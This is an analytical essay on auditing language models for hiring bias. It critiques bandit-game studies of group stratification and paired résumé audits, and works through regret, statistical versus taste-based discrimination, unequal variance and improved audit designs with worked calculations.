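Games like this are called multi-armed bandits, after slot machines. The player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown odds and has to divide the rounds between exploring (trying options to learn about them) and exploiting (choosing the option that looks best so far). Bai et al. (2022) measure performance by regret, the expected number of successes from always choosing the best option minus the expected number from the player's actual choices.

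With equal odds, every policy has an expected 36 successes, so regret is always zero. The model's instruction is to make as many good hires as possible, and a model that completely segregates the city follows it as well as one that rotates through the villages. The game therefore can't show that a model is bad at its assigned task.

The model isn't told that the odds are equal, so it should explore, but how much depends on how likely the villages were to differ, and by how much. Trying the Wekis as doctors is worthwhile only if they might turn out better than the current favourite. If we test a model only in one world, where they never do, we can't tell whether it explores too little in general.

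### How little forty rounds can teach

Four villages and four classes of job make 16 combinations, so a player who explored evenly would average 2.5 hires in each. If two Wekis succeeded in two medical jobs, a player who started with no idea of the odds could be 95% confident only that the Wekis' true success rate in such jobs was between about 29% and 99%.

The few failures that occur will look like differences between villages. Exploring the 16 combinations evenly produces four failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is 1.5%. Nearly every fair-minded player will therefore find that some village has done worse than another in some class of job. Showing that two villages are within ten points of each other in one class of job would take roughly 150 hires from each, or about 2,400 hires to cover all 16 combinations.

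No player can learn in 40 rounds that the villages are equal. A player could assume this from the start, but little in the prompt suggests it. The model learns only each applicant's village and must answer with the name of a village, so a model that looks for links between villages and jobs is following the prompt as written.

The arithmetic of a simple learner shows how easily stratification follows. Imagine a short-sighted Bayesian, a player who updates its estimates correctly but always hires from the village with the highest current estimate and never tries another just to learn about it. If it calculates its estimates like the simulated players in the 2022 game, one success puts the first village at 2/3 and leaves the untried ones at 1/2, so it hires from the same village again. The favourite's estimate stays above 1/2 as long as its successes outnumber its failures, and the player has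 no reason to leave until the failures catch up. At odds of 0.9, the first hire fails 10% of the time. If the first hire succeeds, the failures ever catch up in only one case out of nine. The chance that they never do is

0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8.

In about four out of five classes of job, then, the first village to get a vacancy will keep all ten. A longer game wouldn't change this, because the player in those cases would stay with its first choice for 400 rounds or 4,000.

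If this player learned about each class of job separately, its stratification index would be about 1.2, below the models' average of 1.39 but well above people's 0.84. Compared with this textbook learner, the models look only a little more rigid, and people look more exploratory.

But the yardstick depends on the player's starting assumptions. A short-sighted Bayesian who assumed that a village good at one job is good at all of them would usually hire one village for everything and score close to 0. One who initially expected 90% success from every village would leave a village after its first failure, so the first village chosen would fill all ten vacancies only 39% of the time. Bai and colleagues simulated a more sophisticated learner that sometimes tried uncertain options and generalized between jobs requiring similar degrees of warmth and competence. It also sorted the villages much more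 than simulated agents that hired at random, although it had no motive to favour any group and no limits on its memory.

So stratification in this game isn't evidence of irrationality or of prejudice in the ordinary sense. Wu and colleagues say the models explore too little. To support that, they would need to compare the models with a learner that has stated assumptions and the same goal, but they compare the models only with people and a lottery.

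### Who bears the cost

The regret of zero measures only the mayor's losses, and applicants can still lose out. One Weki applies for each of the ten medical and teaching vacancies, and a lottery would hire 2.5 of them on average. A city that has settled on Wekis as janitors will hire none of them, although nine out of ten would have done the job well.

Wekis may still get ten of the 40 jobs overall, the same number as each of the other groups, so a count of hires would look fair. The loss is in which jobs they get. It won't appear in the mayor's results either, because the success rate stays at 90%. An employer who monitors only the quality of its hires won't notice it. Bai et al. call such effects "collateral damage" to the groups that the decision-maker didn't explore, and describe the same behaviour as adaptive for the individual and harmful to society.

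A segregated record also misleads people who had no part in creating it. In Bai et al.'s second experiment, people who only watched another player's game estimated the four groups' success rates at 89, 75, 65 and 54 out of 100. A manager who looked through the hiring history of a stratified city could form a stereotype in the same way.

How much this harms a group as a whole depends on whether the same pattern recurs elsewhere. Most of the models Wu and colleagues tested produced different arrangements in different runs, so a village shut out of medicine in one city might dominate it in the next. That protection disappears if many employers share one system. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026) introduces a study by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, which found that screening algorithms from a small number of vendors can reject the same applicants again and again, with "clear racial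 disparities". The study concerns screening tools in general, not models that learn from their own hires, but pooled feedback could have a similar effect. If a vendor stored all its clients' hiring outcomes in one shared memory, a few unlucky early hires would count against a group at every company. An auditor should therefore find out whether a tool keeps a separate record for each employer.

The model need not have reasoned badly for any of this to happen. A short-sighted Bayesian would exclude the Wekis from medicine as effectively as a bigot would. Whether an employer may sort people by group when the sorting is accurate is a separate moral and legal question, but here the sorting is inaccurate and gains the employer nothing.

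### Odds that differ by job

One variant of the game seems to answer the objection that equal odds are unrealistic. Wu and colleagues replaced the uniform 90% odds of success with GPT-4o's estimates of realistic odds. In 30 separate conversations, they asked it what percentage of the population could succeed in each of the 20 jobs. The answers ranged from 6% to 87%. Jobs such as doctor had the lowest estimates, followed by jobs such as lawyer and manager, then jobs such as receptionist. Janitor and cashier were among the jobs with the highest estimates.

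GPT-4o then played the game with those odds. Its stratification index was 0.82 with direct prompts and 0.60 when it reasoned first. The researchers had picked GPT-4o because it was the fairest model when every hire had a 10% chance of success. Under the mixed odds, it sorted the villages more than it had at 10%, but less than at 90%.

This is useful evidence that the original result doesn't depend on jobs that almost anyone can do, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the odds vary by job and not by group. A Tufa, an Aima, a Reku and a Weki all have the same small chance of succeeding as a doctor. The expected number of successes is again the same under every policy, and any belief that the villages differ is again false by construction.

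The elicited odds aren't very realistic for hiring either. Few people in the general population could become doctors, but the people who apply for a doctor's job mostly have medical degrees. The relevant base rate is the share of applicants who would succeed, which is likely to be far higher and to vary less from job to job.

### When the villages really do differ

Two experiments in the appendices of Wu and colleagues' paper address the objection. In one, each village was secretly best suited to one class of job, and the researchers ran the game with and without the diversity bonus. The bonus lowered the rate of successful hires because it drew the models away from the villages that were better at the work. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the bonus as a general remedy, since an employer seldom knows beforehand whether groups differ in their odds of success.

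The size of the bonus makes the problem worse. Over 40 rounds, an evenly mixed city earns about 15 more bonus points than a completely segregated one. A player who wants the highest total should mix the villages unless sorting them would bring more than 15 extra successes, a difference far larger than most employers would face. A smaller bonus would still break ties between equally good groups without overriding evidence of a large gap.

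The same experiment shows a limit of the stratification index. If every village in a city has its own best class of job, a player who knows the odds and wants the most successes will segregate the city completely and score 2. The index measures how much a player sorts people by village, and that sorting is an error only when there are no real differences between villages. An auditor who introduces such differences therefore needs another measure.

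The other experiment used unequal odds. Each village had a 90% chance of success in its best class of job, 85% and 80% in two others, and 75% in its worst. A player who knew these odds could expect 36 successes in 40 rounds, compared with 33 by choosing villages at random. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash played 30 games under each prompt, and the researchers then asked them which village was most likely to succeed at a job from each class.

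| Village named | After 40 rounds | After 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 26.3% | 26.2% |
| Second-best | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Third | 21.5% | 24.4% |
| Worst | 23.3% | 18.9% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that early feedback influenced the models so easily that they couldn't adapt their exploration, even when told they had 80 rounds.

They don't report how well anyone could have done. Suppose a player hired from every village equally often and named the one with the most successes in that class, guessing when there was a tie. With two hires from each village, the player would name the best one 31% of the time, and with three hires, 34%. Forty rounds allow an average of 2.5, so even this player would be wrong about two times in three. Most of the models' failure therefore comes from the difficulty of the task. Their score, which has a margin of error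 of about four points, is only slightly below this player's.

The 80-round games are better evidence. With five hires from each village, the same player would name the best one 39% of the time, 13 points more often than the models did. The extra rounds should have improved the models' answers but didn't. However, the models had instructions to make successful hires, not to identify the best village, and a player who pursues successes will explore less evenly. The models did learn something, because after 80 rounds they named the worst village clearly less often than chance, and one of the two better villages in 57% of answers.

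The question requires the model to choose one village, even if it rates the villages about equally. It would be better to ask for each village's success rate out of 100, as Bai et al. did with people, because the answers would show the size of any difference the model estimates.

### Whether the effect is about people at all

If models settle too quickly on any option that works, the villages may be incidental. Several studies have tested models on bandit and search problems that don't involve hiring.

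In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 to look for gold coins on Planet X or Planet Y. Each prompt listed the results of all earlier visits, and the model answered with a single letter. They ran 200 games of 100 visits each for every combination of model and settings. In one version, both planets had gold on 25% of visits. At temperature 0, the models still made at least 80% of their visits to the same planet in 90% to 97% of games. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 9% of the time.

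This stubbornness did not hurt their results, as in Toma City. They found gold on about 25 out of 100 visits, the rate expected under any policy. People in an earlier experiment with the same odds split their visits almost evenly.

In another version, Planet X had gold on 75% of visits and Planet Y on 25%. At temperature 0, the models went to the better planet 95% to 98% of the time. Their best scores were about 73 to 74 finds, which Wang and colleagues count as falling short of an oracle, a player who knows the odds from the start and expects 75. That standard is too strict, because any learner needs a few visits to find out which planet is better. Each visit to the worse planet yields half a find less on average, so the shortfall amounts to two to four such visits.

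But the result also overstates how well the models learned, because they almost always tried Planet X first, and Planet X was always the better one. A model that stuck with its first choice regardless of the results would have looked like an excellent learner. If Wang and colleagues had made Y the better planet in half the games, they could have distinguished such a model from one that learned.

Their statistical model of the choices raises a further doubt, about whether such patterns reflect beliefs. It gives each planet a value V, which moves towards the latest result r at a learning rate A:

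new V = old V + A(r − old V).

The probability of choosing Y is then

1 / (1 + e^(−τ(V_Y − V_X))),

where a higher τ means that the better-valued planet wins more reliably. Wang and colleagues capped τ at 5, and nearly all the estimates ended up at the cap. They interpret this as slow learning combined with almost deterministic choice. Yet when both planets pay 25% of the time, their values will seldom be much more than 0.25 apart. With τ at 5, a difference of 0.25 gives the favourite only a 78% chance on each visit, which is much too low to explain a model that switches after 3% of failures. One possibility is that the models were partly repeating their own last answer, whatever they had learned about the planets. Wang and colleagues suggest adding such repetition to the model in future work. The same could be true of a model that keeps hiring Wekis as janitors, which is another reason to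 ask for its estimates as well as its choices.

Models also commit early in tasks where doing so worsens their results. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared models with standard bandit algorithms, including Thompson sampling. When the prompt didn't tell the models to explore, they often settled early on worse options. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple strategies that divided a fixed budget between exploring and exploiting beat the models on every task. One task was to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, and the models often spent most of their attempts around the first peak they found.

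These results make it unlikely that the behaviour in Toma City depends on the options being groups of people, but the labels could still matter. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that associations with the options' names bias how models explore, and a word for a kind of person may carry stronger associations than "Planet X". Wu and colleagues changed the setting to refugees and conscripts, but both still involve groups of people.

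A control condition would show whether the sorting depends on the options being people. The answer wouldn't change the result for the Wekis, but it would affect the remedy. An auditor could keep the 40 rounds, the odds and the four classes, but replace the villages with four brands of seed and the jobs with 20 kinds of soil. If a model sorts seeds as strongly as it sorts people, training it to avoid social stereotypes probably won't help, and the remedy is to change how it explores. An auditor could test telling it to try every option several times before settling, since the appeals to fairness that Wu and colleagues added to the prompt didn't mention exploration.

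### A design that varies the true difference

An auditor doesn't have to decide how much real groups differ, because the audit can test several true differences, including zero, and measure how well the model follows the evidence in each case.

Take a game with one kind of job, 20 vacancies and two groups, in which members of the better group succeed 90% of the time and members of the other 70%. Always hiring from the better group yields 20 × 0.9 = 18 successes on average. An even split yields 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.7 = 16. If the model hires from the better group k times, it can expect

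14 + 0.2k

successes. This is a better score than the actual number of successes because it leaves out the luck of individual hires, which would move the result of an evenly split game by about 1.7 in either direction.

The average of this score over many games isn't enough, though. A player who picks a group by coin toss and never switches has 18 expected successes in half its games and 14 in the other half. Its average is 16, the same as that of a player who splits the jobs evenly and learns nothing. The auditor should also report how k varies between games.

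For comparison, a simple learner could hire three people from each group and then give the remaining 14 jobs to the group with more successes, tossing a coin if the groups are tied.

| True odds of the two groups | Always the better group | Even split | Simple learner | How often it settles on the better group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 18 | 18 | 18 | No better group |
| 90% and 80% | 18 | 17 | 17.2 | 62% |
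| 90% and 70% | 18 | 16 | 16.6 | 71% |
| 90% and 50% | 18 | 14 | 16.0 | 86% |

Small differences between groups are hard to detect, but missing them does little harm. With a gap of ten points, the simple learner settles on the wrong group in 38% of games, yet it still does slightly better than an even split. A gap of 40 points is much easier to detect, and ignoring it means four fewer successes. An equal-odds audit has no gap, so a false impression does the employer the least harm there. A model might look bad in that audit but behave sensibly when the gap is larger, or the reverse.

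The simple learner is only a minimum standard. With two groups and 20 rounds, a program can list every possible record of successes and failures and work backwards from the last round to find the best choice after each one. This gives the score of an ideal learner. Even an ideal learner can't reach 18 when the odds differ, because its first hire is a guess. The auditor has to tell the program beforehand how likely each pair of odds is, and should try more than one assumption, since the calculations for Toma City showed how much the results depend on it.

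That benchmark tests how well the model chooses whom to try. A second one tests how well it reads the results. After the game, the auditor asks the model to estimate each group's success rate and calculates what an ideal learner would conclude from the same record. The model's error then splits into two parts:

model's estimate − truth = (model's estimate − ideal estimate) + (ideal estimate − truth).

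Suppose both groups really succeed 90% of the time, and the model has hired 18 people from group A, of whom 16 succeeded, and two from group B, of whom one did. A learner who started with no idea of the odds would estimate 85% for A and 50% for B. If the model estimates 20% for B, it is 70 points too low. Misreading the record accounts for 30 of those points, and the record itself accounts for the other 40. The model is partly responsible for the second part because it hired only two people from B, but fixing that part would take more exploration rather than better reasoning.

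In one condition of their experiments with people, Bai et al. gave the four villages different odds of success, at 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%. Both the participants and the simulated learner mostly found the best village, and their estimates were more accurate than in the equal-odds condition, but they stayed wrong about the villages they had rarely chosen. So even when groups really differ, an employer can misjudge the ones it seldom hires from, and the real differences would not support those judgements.

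For an audit of models, that condition needs two changes. Gaps of 40 or 80 points are too easy, so most games should use gaps of 20 points or less. The better group and the order in which the prompt lists the groups should also change at random from game to game. In Bai et al.'s experiment the Rekus always had the best odds, and with a language model that would repeat the problem of Planet X. An auditor would need about 90 games to tell the simple learner's 16.6 from the stubborn player's 16 at odds of 90% and 70%.

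Games with different odds also reveal a failure that equal odds hide. A model trained to spread its hires evenly and to answer that all groups are the same, whatever the results, would get a perfect score in Toma City, because its fixed answer happens to be true there. With odds of 90% and 50%, it would average four fewer successes in every 20 hires than if it hired only from the better group, and it would report no difference after seeing one group fail half the time. The objector is right that such a model hasn't learned to judge people accurately, and an audit that uses only equal odds can't distinguish it from one that has.

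## What a non-zero gap shows about bias

A well-run paired audit shows whether the cue to an applicant's group caused a change in the decisions. When GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, the names caused the gap, at least for the prompt, postings and profiles that Gao and colleagues used. No fact about real applicants could overturn this conclusion.

Many economists would call this gap discrimination without further evidence. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) defines discrimination as differential treatment of otherwise identical people from different social groups. The reader who objected to equal odds wanted bias to mean a departure from the ground truth instead. To show bias in that sense, the auditor needs to know what gap an accurate model would produce on the same résumés.

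### One measurement, two unknowns

As before, q(x, g) is the model's estimate for an applicant from group g with résumé x. Let p(x, g) be the share of such applicants who would actually succeed, and let e(x, g) be the model's error, q(x, g) − p(x, g). Then

q(x, a) − q(x, b) = [p(x, a) − p(x, b)] + [e(x, a) − e(x, b)].

The left side is the observed gap. The first bracket is the gap an accurate predictor would show, and the second is the difference between the model's errors for the two groups.

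A paired audit measures only the observed gap, on the left side of the equation. If that gap is 3 points, the accurate gap could be 3 with no difference in error, 0 with a difference of 3, or −2 with a difference of 5. Testing more pairs makes the estimate of the observed gap more precise but doesn't separate the accurate gap from the difference in error. An error that affects both groups equally cancels out, so a model could overrate everyone by 20 points and show no gap.

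### What an accurate model would do with identical résumés

It may seem that an accurate model should always give identical résumés the same score. The standard theory of statistical discrimination, which economists developed in the 1970s, explains why it might not. A résumé is an imperfect measure of ability. Some applicants look better on paper than they are, and an unusually good résumé is more likely to flatter its owner than an average one. The best estimate therefore lies somewhere between what the résumé suggests and the average for the group the applicant comes from:

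estimate = r × signal + (1 − r) × group mean.

The signal is the level of performance that the résumé suggests. The reliability, r, is the share of the variation in signals within a group that reflects real differences in performance. A candidate's predicted performance depends only on the résumé when r is 1 and only on the group mean when r is 0.

Suppose that two résumés both signal 70 on a 100-point scale of job performance, that reliability is 0.8, and that the average applicant scores 50 in group A and 46 in group B. These means are invented. The accurate estimates are

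A: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66

B: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 46 = 65.2

The accurate gap is 0.8 points, a fifth of the difference between the groups, because the résumé already accounts for the rest of that difference. A gap of 3 points is therefore 2.2 points too large. A model with no gap is 0.8 points below the accurate figure, so by the objector's standard it is slightly biased in favour of B, although it would pass any paired audit.

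The accurate gap depends on how much the résumé reveals. If reliability were 0.5, the estimates would be 60 and 58, and the accurate gap would rise to 2. The gap also depends on who applies, because the means have to describe the applicants for this job, who can differ from the general population. Bohren and colleagues give the example of an employer who knows the true averages of two populations but underrates one group's applicants because he doesn't realize that the more able members of that group are more likely to apply.

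Even the direction of the accurate gap can change. The calculation assumed that a résumé signalling 70 means the same thing in both groups. Suppose that members of group B had to clear a higher bar for the same credentials, perhaps because their managers promoted them less readily, and that they are on average four points better than their résumés suggest. The B résumé should then count as 74, and the accurate estimate is

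0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 46 = 68.4.

That is 2.4 points above the estimate for A, although the average B applicant is still four points worse. In this example, a hidden hurdle of one point would cancel the difference in means. A model that favours Black or female applicants could therefore be correcting for such a hurdle, overcorrecting for it, or reacting to something unrelated to performance, and the gap would have the same sign in each case.

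### False beliefs and tastes look the same

Economists usually distinguish statistical discrimination from taste-based discrimination, in which an employer treats a group worse out of dislike rather than because of beliefs about its performance. For a language model, "taste" can mean any adjustment based on group that doesn't come from an estimate of performance, such as a tendency learned in training to favour certain names.

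Bohren and colleagues add that the beliefs behind statistical discrimination may be false, and show that this makes the source of a gap much harder to identify. In the example, at least three kinds of model would produce a gap of 3:

| What the model does | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Believes that the group means are 50 and 35 | 66 | 63 |
| Knows the means but treats reliability as 0.25 | 55 | 52 |
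| Estimates both applicants accurately, then takes 2.2 points off B | 66 | 63 |

The first model's scores reflect a false assumption about group B, the second's reflect a false assumption about résumés, and the third's reflect a preference between groups. The first and third models give the same scores, so no amount of testing with this pair of résumés could distinguish them.

Performance data would help, but only partly. An auditor who knew the true means and the true reliability could calculate that accurate use of group membership would produce a gap of only 0.8 points, so the model must be doing something more. Researchers often attribute the remaining 2.2 points to taste, but that is justified only if the model's beliefs are accurate. Bohren and colleagues prove that, without this assumption, outcome data can rule out accurate statistical discrimination but can't establish what is causing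 the gap instead.

A gap of exactly 0.8 would not prove that the model's beliefs are accurate either. A model might believe that the groups are ten points apart, which creates a gap of 2, and also routinely add 1.2 points to B's score. The two errors cancel in this audit but might not in the next task. Bohren and colleagues describe an employer who underrates a group's ability but favours its members for entry-level jobs, then passes them over for promotion.

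Economists have rarely studied false beliefs as a source of discrimination. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical studies of discrimination published in ten leading journals between 1990 and 2018. All but three found discrimination, and 49 tested whether it came from taste or belief. Only seven tested whether the beliefs were wrong.

Their own experiment shows how misleading the usual inference can be. They recruited some people as workers, who answered a set of questions, and others as employers, who each saw 20 workers' profiles and named the highest wage they would pay each worker. The profiles listed nationality, gender, age and details such as favourite drinks, but not performance. The employers offered less to Americans than to Indians, and less to women than to men. The Americans had done slightly better than the Indians, though the difference wasn't statistically significant,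 so an analyst who assumed the employers' beliefs were accurate would have concluded that they disliked Americans. Women had done worse than men by more than the difference in wages, so the same analyst would have concluded that the employers disliked men.

When the researchers then asked the employers what they believed, the employers thought that the Americans had done much worse than the Indians and the women only slightly worse than the men. These mistaken beliefs explained most of the nationality gap and a large part of the gender gap. After seeing the true averages, the employers changed their offers to ten more workers in the direction that corrected the mistakes.

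An auditor can follow the same steps with a language model: collect its decisions, ask for its estimate of each group's average performance, supply the true averages and test again. But a model's answer to a direct question about race or gender may not match whatever drives its decisions, as Karvonen and Marks found when they read models' written reasoning. The change in the gap after the model gets the true averages is better evidence than its stated estimates. It still isn't conclusive, because mentioning group averages could itself prompt the model to treat the groups alike.

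The source of the 2.2-point error doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the scores are accurate, but it does matter for choosing a remedy. Accurate information in the prompt might correct a false belief, but it wouldn't necessarily change a habit.

### When one group varies more than the other

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a different problem with paired audits in 1993. When a decision depends on meeting a standard, a difference in how much the members of two groups vary can by itself create a gap, even if the groups are equally good on average. Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* set out the problem formally in 2012 and proposed a remedy.

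In a hypothetical job, success depends partly on what the résumé shows and partly on qualities it doesn't show. These unseen qualities average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 in group A and 1.2 in group B. An applicant with a weak résumé meets the job's standard only if their unseen qualities are above +1, while one with a strong résumé meets it unless they are below −1.

| | A applicants who meet the standard | B applicants who meet the standard | Accurate gap |
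|---|---|---|---|
| Weak résumé | 16% | 20% | −4 points |
| Strong résumé | 84% | 80% | +4 points |

The more variable group has more people who are exceptionally good or exceptionally bad in ways their résumés don't show. This raises the group's odds of success among people with weak résumés, who need to be exceptionally good in other ways, and lowers them among people with strong résumés, who only need to avoid being exceptionally bad.

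A model that reported these percentages would be completely accurate and would not underrate either group's average. Yet an audit would show a preference for B if it used only weak résumés, a preference for A if it used only strong ones, and no preference if it used equal numbers of both.

This also complicates comparisons between models. Two models can judge the same profiles accurately and still have opposite gaps if one advances applicants more readily than the other. Gao and colleagues had fourteen models answer yes or no about the same profiles, and some said yes far more often than others. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of applicants, and GPT-oss-120b only 13%. Suppose that two models both make the accurate estimates in the table. One advances anybody with at least an 18% chance of meeting the standard, so it takes the weak B applicant and rejects the weak A applicant. The other requires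 at least an 82% chance, so it takes the strong A applicant and rejects the strong B applicant. The models agree about every applicant's chances, but their gaps have opposite signs. Nothing suggests that different thresholds caused the reversal between GPT-3.5-turbo and later models, but the published gaps can't rule it out.

The problem largely disappears if the model predicts how well an applicant will perform instead of whether the applicant will meet a standard. With equal averages and identical résumés, an accurate prediction of performance is the same for both groups, even if one group varies more than the other. Neumark makes the same point about employers who offer wages in proportion to expected productivity. An auditor should therefore ask the model for predicted performance as well as a yes-or-no answer. If a gap appears only in the yes-or-no answers, unequal variation is one possible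 cause.

Neumark argues that gaps of this kind mostly result from the study's design. Researchers usually give all their fictitious applicants similar qualifications, whereas real applicants range from weak to strong. He wants to separate the effect of one group's qualifications varying more than another's from a penalty that would apply to a group's members at every level of qualification.

### Varying the quality of the résumés

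His remedy relies on a side effect of unequal variation. If unseen qualities vary more in group B, the visible ones decide less, so improving the résumé should raise B's success rate by less than A's. In the table above, a better résumé takes A from 16% to 84% but B only from 20% to 80%. The relation between résumé quality x and the share of applicants who pass is

A: Φ(βx − c)

B: Φ((βx − c + γ) / σ)

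Here Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a percentage using the normal curve. The number β is the value of a better résumé, c is the standard, and σ is the relative spread of group B. The number γ is the penalty (if negative) or bonus (if positive) that B applicants get at every level of quality.

To find σ and γ, the auditor converts the pass rates back into standard deviations. For A, 16% and 84% correspond to −1 and +1, a distance of 2. For B, 20% and 80% correspond to about −0.83 and +0.83, a distance of 1.67. The relative spread is 2/1.67 = 1.2. The midpoint is zero for both groups, so there is no penalty.

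Now suppose that the B applicants' pass rates are 11% and 66%. These correspond to −1.23 and +0.41, a distance of 1.64, so the relative spread is again about 1.2. But the midpoint is −0.41, and multiplying it by the spread gives a penalty of half a unit. The same penalty applies to weak and strong résumés, which we couldn't have seen from the raw gaps of 5 points for weak résumés and 18 for strong ones.

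Neumark tried the method on Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, which happened to include better and worse résumés. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-named applicants, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-named applicants. Neumark estimated that unseen qualities varied 1.15 to 1.37 times as much among the Black applicants, depending on the analysis, though none of these ratios differed significantly from 1. With that variation held constant, the estimated penalty for Black applicants was 5 to 9 percentage points, compared with a raw gap of about 3. If these estimates are right, the original experiment understated discrimination. But they are much less certain than the raw gap, with standard errors of about 4 points instead of 0.6 or 0.7.

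The correction weakened the evidence from some other experiments. In 2019, Neumark and Rich applied it to the ten experiments they could find with suitable data (*Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*). The housing results were robust to the correction, but just over half of the labour market estimates fell to nearly zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Losing significance is weak evidence that there was no discrimination, because the correction makes every estimate noisier. But an estimate that changes sign is a good reason not to treat the size of a raw gap as the amount of discrimination.

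The method depends on strong assumptions. The most important is that a qualification adds the same amount to applicants' perceived productivity in both groups, so that any difference in its effect on callbacks comes from unequal variation. An auditor can partly check this by varying several qualifications. If a degree, an extra year of experience and a language all matter less for group B by the same factor, unequal variation is a plausible explanation. If only the degree matters less, the model may be giving less weight to B applicants' degrees.

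*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash estimate freelance programmers' chances of being hired. The study combined 10,800 invented profiles with 16 project descriptions and varied every feature independently to measure its causal effect. Whether a name suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man made little difference on average, but the model weighed signals of competence differently for different groups. These unequal weights don't prove error, because a signal may be more reliable for one group than for another, and an accurate model would then weigh it differently.

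An auditor of language models can easily produce weak, average and strong versions of a résumé. This is worth doing even without Neumark's calculation, because comparing the gap at each quality level would show whether the average hides opposite effects. Gao and colleagues' profiles already vary in school, grades and job history. If these differ enough to change how often a model's answer is yes, the researchers could check for such effects without running another audit.

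### Changing how much the résumé says

Another way to separate beliefs from tastes is to give the model more information. As a résumé becomes more informative, an employer should rely less on beliefs about the group, so a gap that comes from those beliefs should shrink, while one that comes from taste should stay.

Bohren and colleagues show that this works if the extra information is of the same kind. In the earlier example, suppose the signal of 70 comes from one performance review and the auditor adds three equally informative reviews that also average 70. Reliability rises from 0.8 to 0.94. The gap falls from 3 to 0.9 for the model with the false belief that the groups are 15 points apart, but only to 2.4 for the model with accurate beliefs and a taste worth 2.2 points. The auditor can now distinguish the two models, which had identical scores before.

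*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test on ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers took 300 real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction and made three versions of each, one labelled "Gender: Male", one "Gender: Female" and one with no label. Each model scored the versions separately from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked them from 1 (best) to 3. The female version ranked higher on average for all ten models, and the difference was significant in at least one industry for seven of them.

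They then cut the résumés into passages and kept a random 10%, 40% or 60% of them. To test whether the gap changed with length, they fitted the equation

rank gap = α + β × log(number of words),

with a separate α for each résumé. A positive rank gap means that the model ranked the woman higher. They took β as the measure of statistical discrimination and α as the measure of taste. For eight of the ten models, β wasn't significantly different from zero, so they concluded that these models' preference for women was a matter of taste and would be much the same for résumés of any length.

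The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The researchers required a p-value below 0.0005 because they ran about 100 tests across the study. This protects against false alarms but makes real changes easy to miss. Six of the ten models have p-values below 0.05 for β. If we correct only for the ten tests of this question, four remain significant, including GPT-4o.

The changes also go in different directions. As the résumé grew, the gap in favor of women shrank for three of the six models (Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) and grew for the other three. Statistical discrimination could explain the shrinking gaps if those models predicted better performance from women and relied less on gender when they had more information. It could explain the growing gaps only if those models predicted worse performance from women but also favored them for a separate reason, strongly enough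 to outweigh that prediction.

A more basic problem with α is that it is the gap the equation predicts for a one-word résumé, where the logarithm is zero, whereas a taste-based bias is the gap that remains when the model has complete information about the candidate. For Llama 3 8B, α is −0.165 and β is 0.0383, and the researchers interpret the negative α as a taste-based bias against women. For a 600-word résumé, however, the same equation predicts a gap of 0.08 in favour of women, and the model did rank women slightly higher in all three industries when it was given the full résumés.

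Cutting passages at random also changes the kind of information in a résumé, not just the amount. It may remove a degree from one résumé and a list of hobbies from another, and Bohren and colleagues show that adding or removing different kinds of information can't separate tastes from beliefs. For instance, a model may treat a degree as more informative about men and a job history as more informative about women. The shorter résumés also made the applicants look weaker, particularly because the prompt instructed the models to rate "the sufficiency of the information". A change in the gap could therefore be the effect of résumé quality that Heckman and Siegelman described.

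Wang and colleagues tested whether men's scores varied more than women's and found no significant difference. But the test measured variation in the models' scores, so it can't show whether the models scored candidates as if unseen ability varied more in one gender than the other.

An auditor could fix the design by changing only the number of performance reviews or work samples while keeping their average quality the same. The auditor should measure the gap in scores, because ranks don't show how far apart two versions are. If the gap approaches zero as reviews or samples are added, the cause is probably a belief. If it levels off above zero, a taste probably causes at least part of it.

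### Where in training the gap arises

Knowing whether a gap comes from a belief or a taste doesn't show how the model acquired that belief or taste. A base model, which has learned only from raw text, has picked up both facts about groups and prejudices against them. Post-training may then teach the model to avoid discrimination, overcorrect for it or copy the preferences of the people who rate its answers. Either stage could make a gap more or less accurate.

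Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training explains why GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names and several later models favoured Black ones. This is plausible, but they tested only finished models, which also differ in training text, size and architecture. Running the same audit on a model before and after post-training would test the explanation directly.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten open models from different developers, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. They used job data to generate realistic vacancies and applicants for 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Each prompt described a vacancy and two applicants, and the model chose one for an interview. The researchers changed one applicant's name to signal race and gender, and the graduation year to suggest an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. They ran every version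 20 times, ten with each applicant first, which gave 121,600 decisions per model.

The table shows how much each cue changed an applicant's chance of selection, averaged over the ten models.

| Cue | Base models | Post-trained models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black rather than white name | −0.3 points | +1.2 points | +1.5 points |
| Woman's rather than man's name | +2.0 points | +3.1 points | +1.1 points |
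| Older rather than younger | −2.1 points | −5.7 points | −3.6 points |

Two models account for nearly all of the average change in the race gap, so the average does not show that post-training generally reverses a preference for white names. Post-training changed the gap from −7.1 to −0.2 points in Gemma 3 and from −6.5 to +1.0 in IBM's Granite 4. Without these two, the average change is close to zero. Half of the models significantly favoured Black names before post-training. Post-training can evidently remove a large bias against Black applicants, but most of these models did not have one beforehand.

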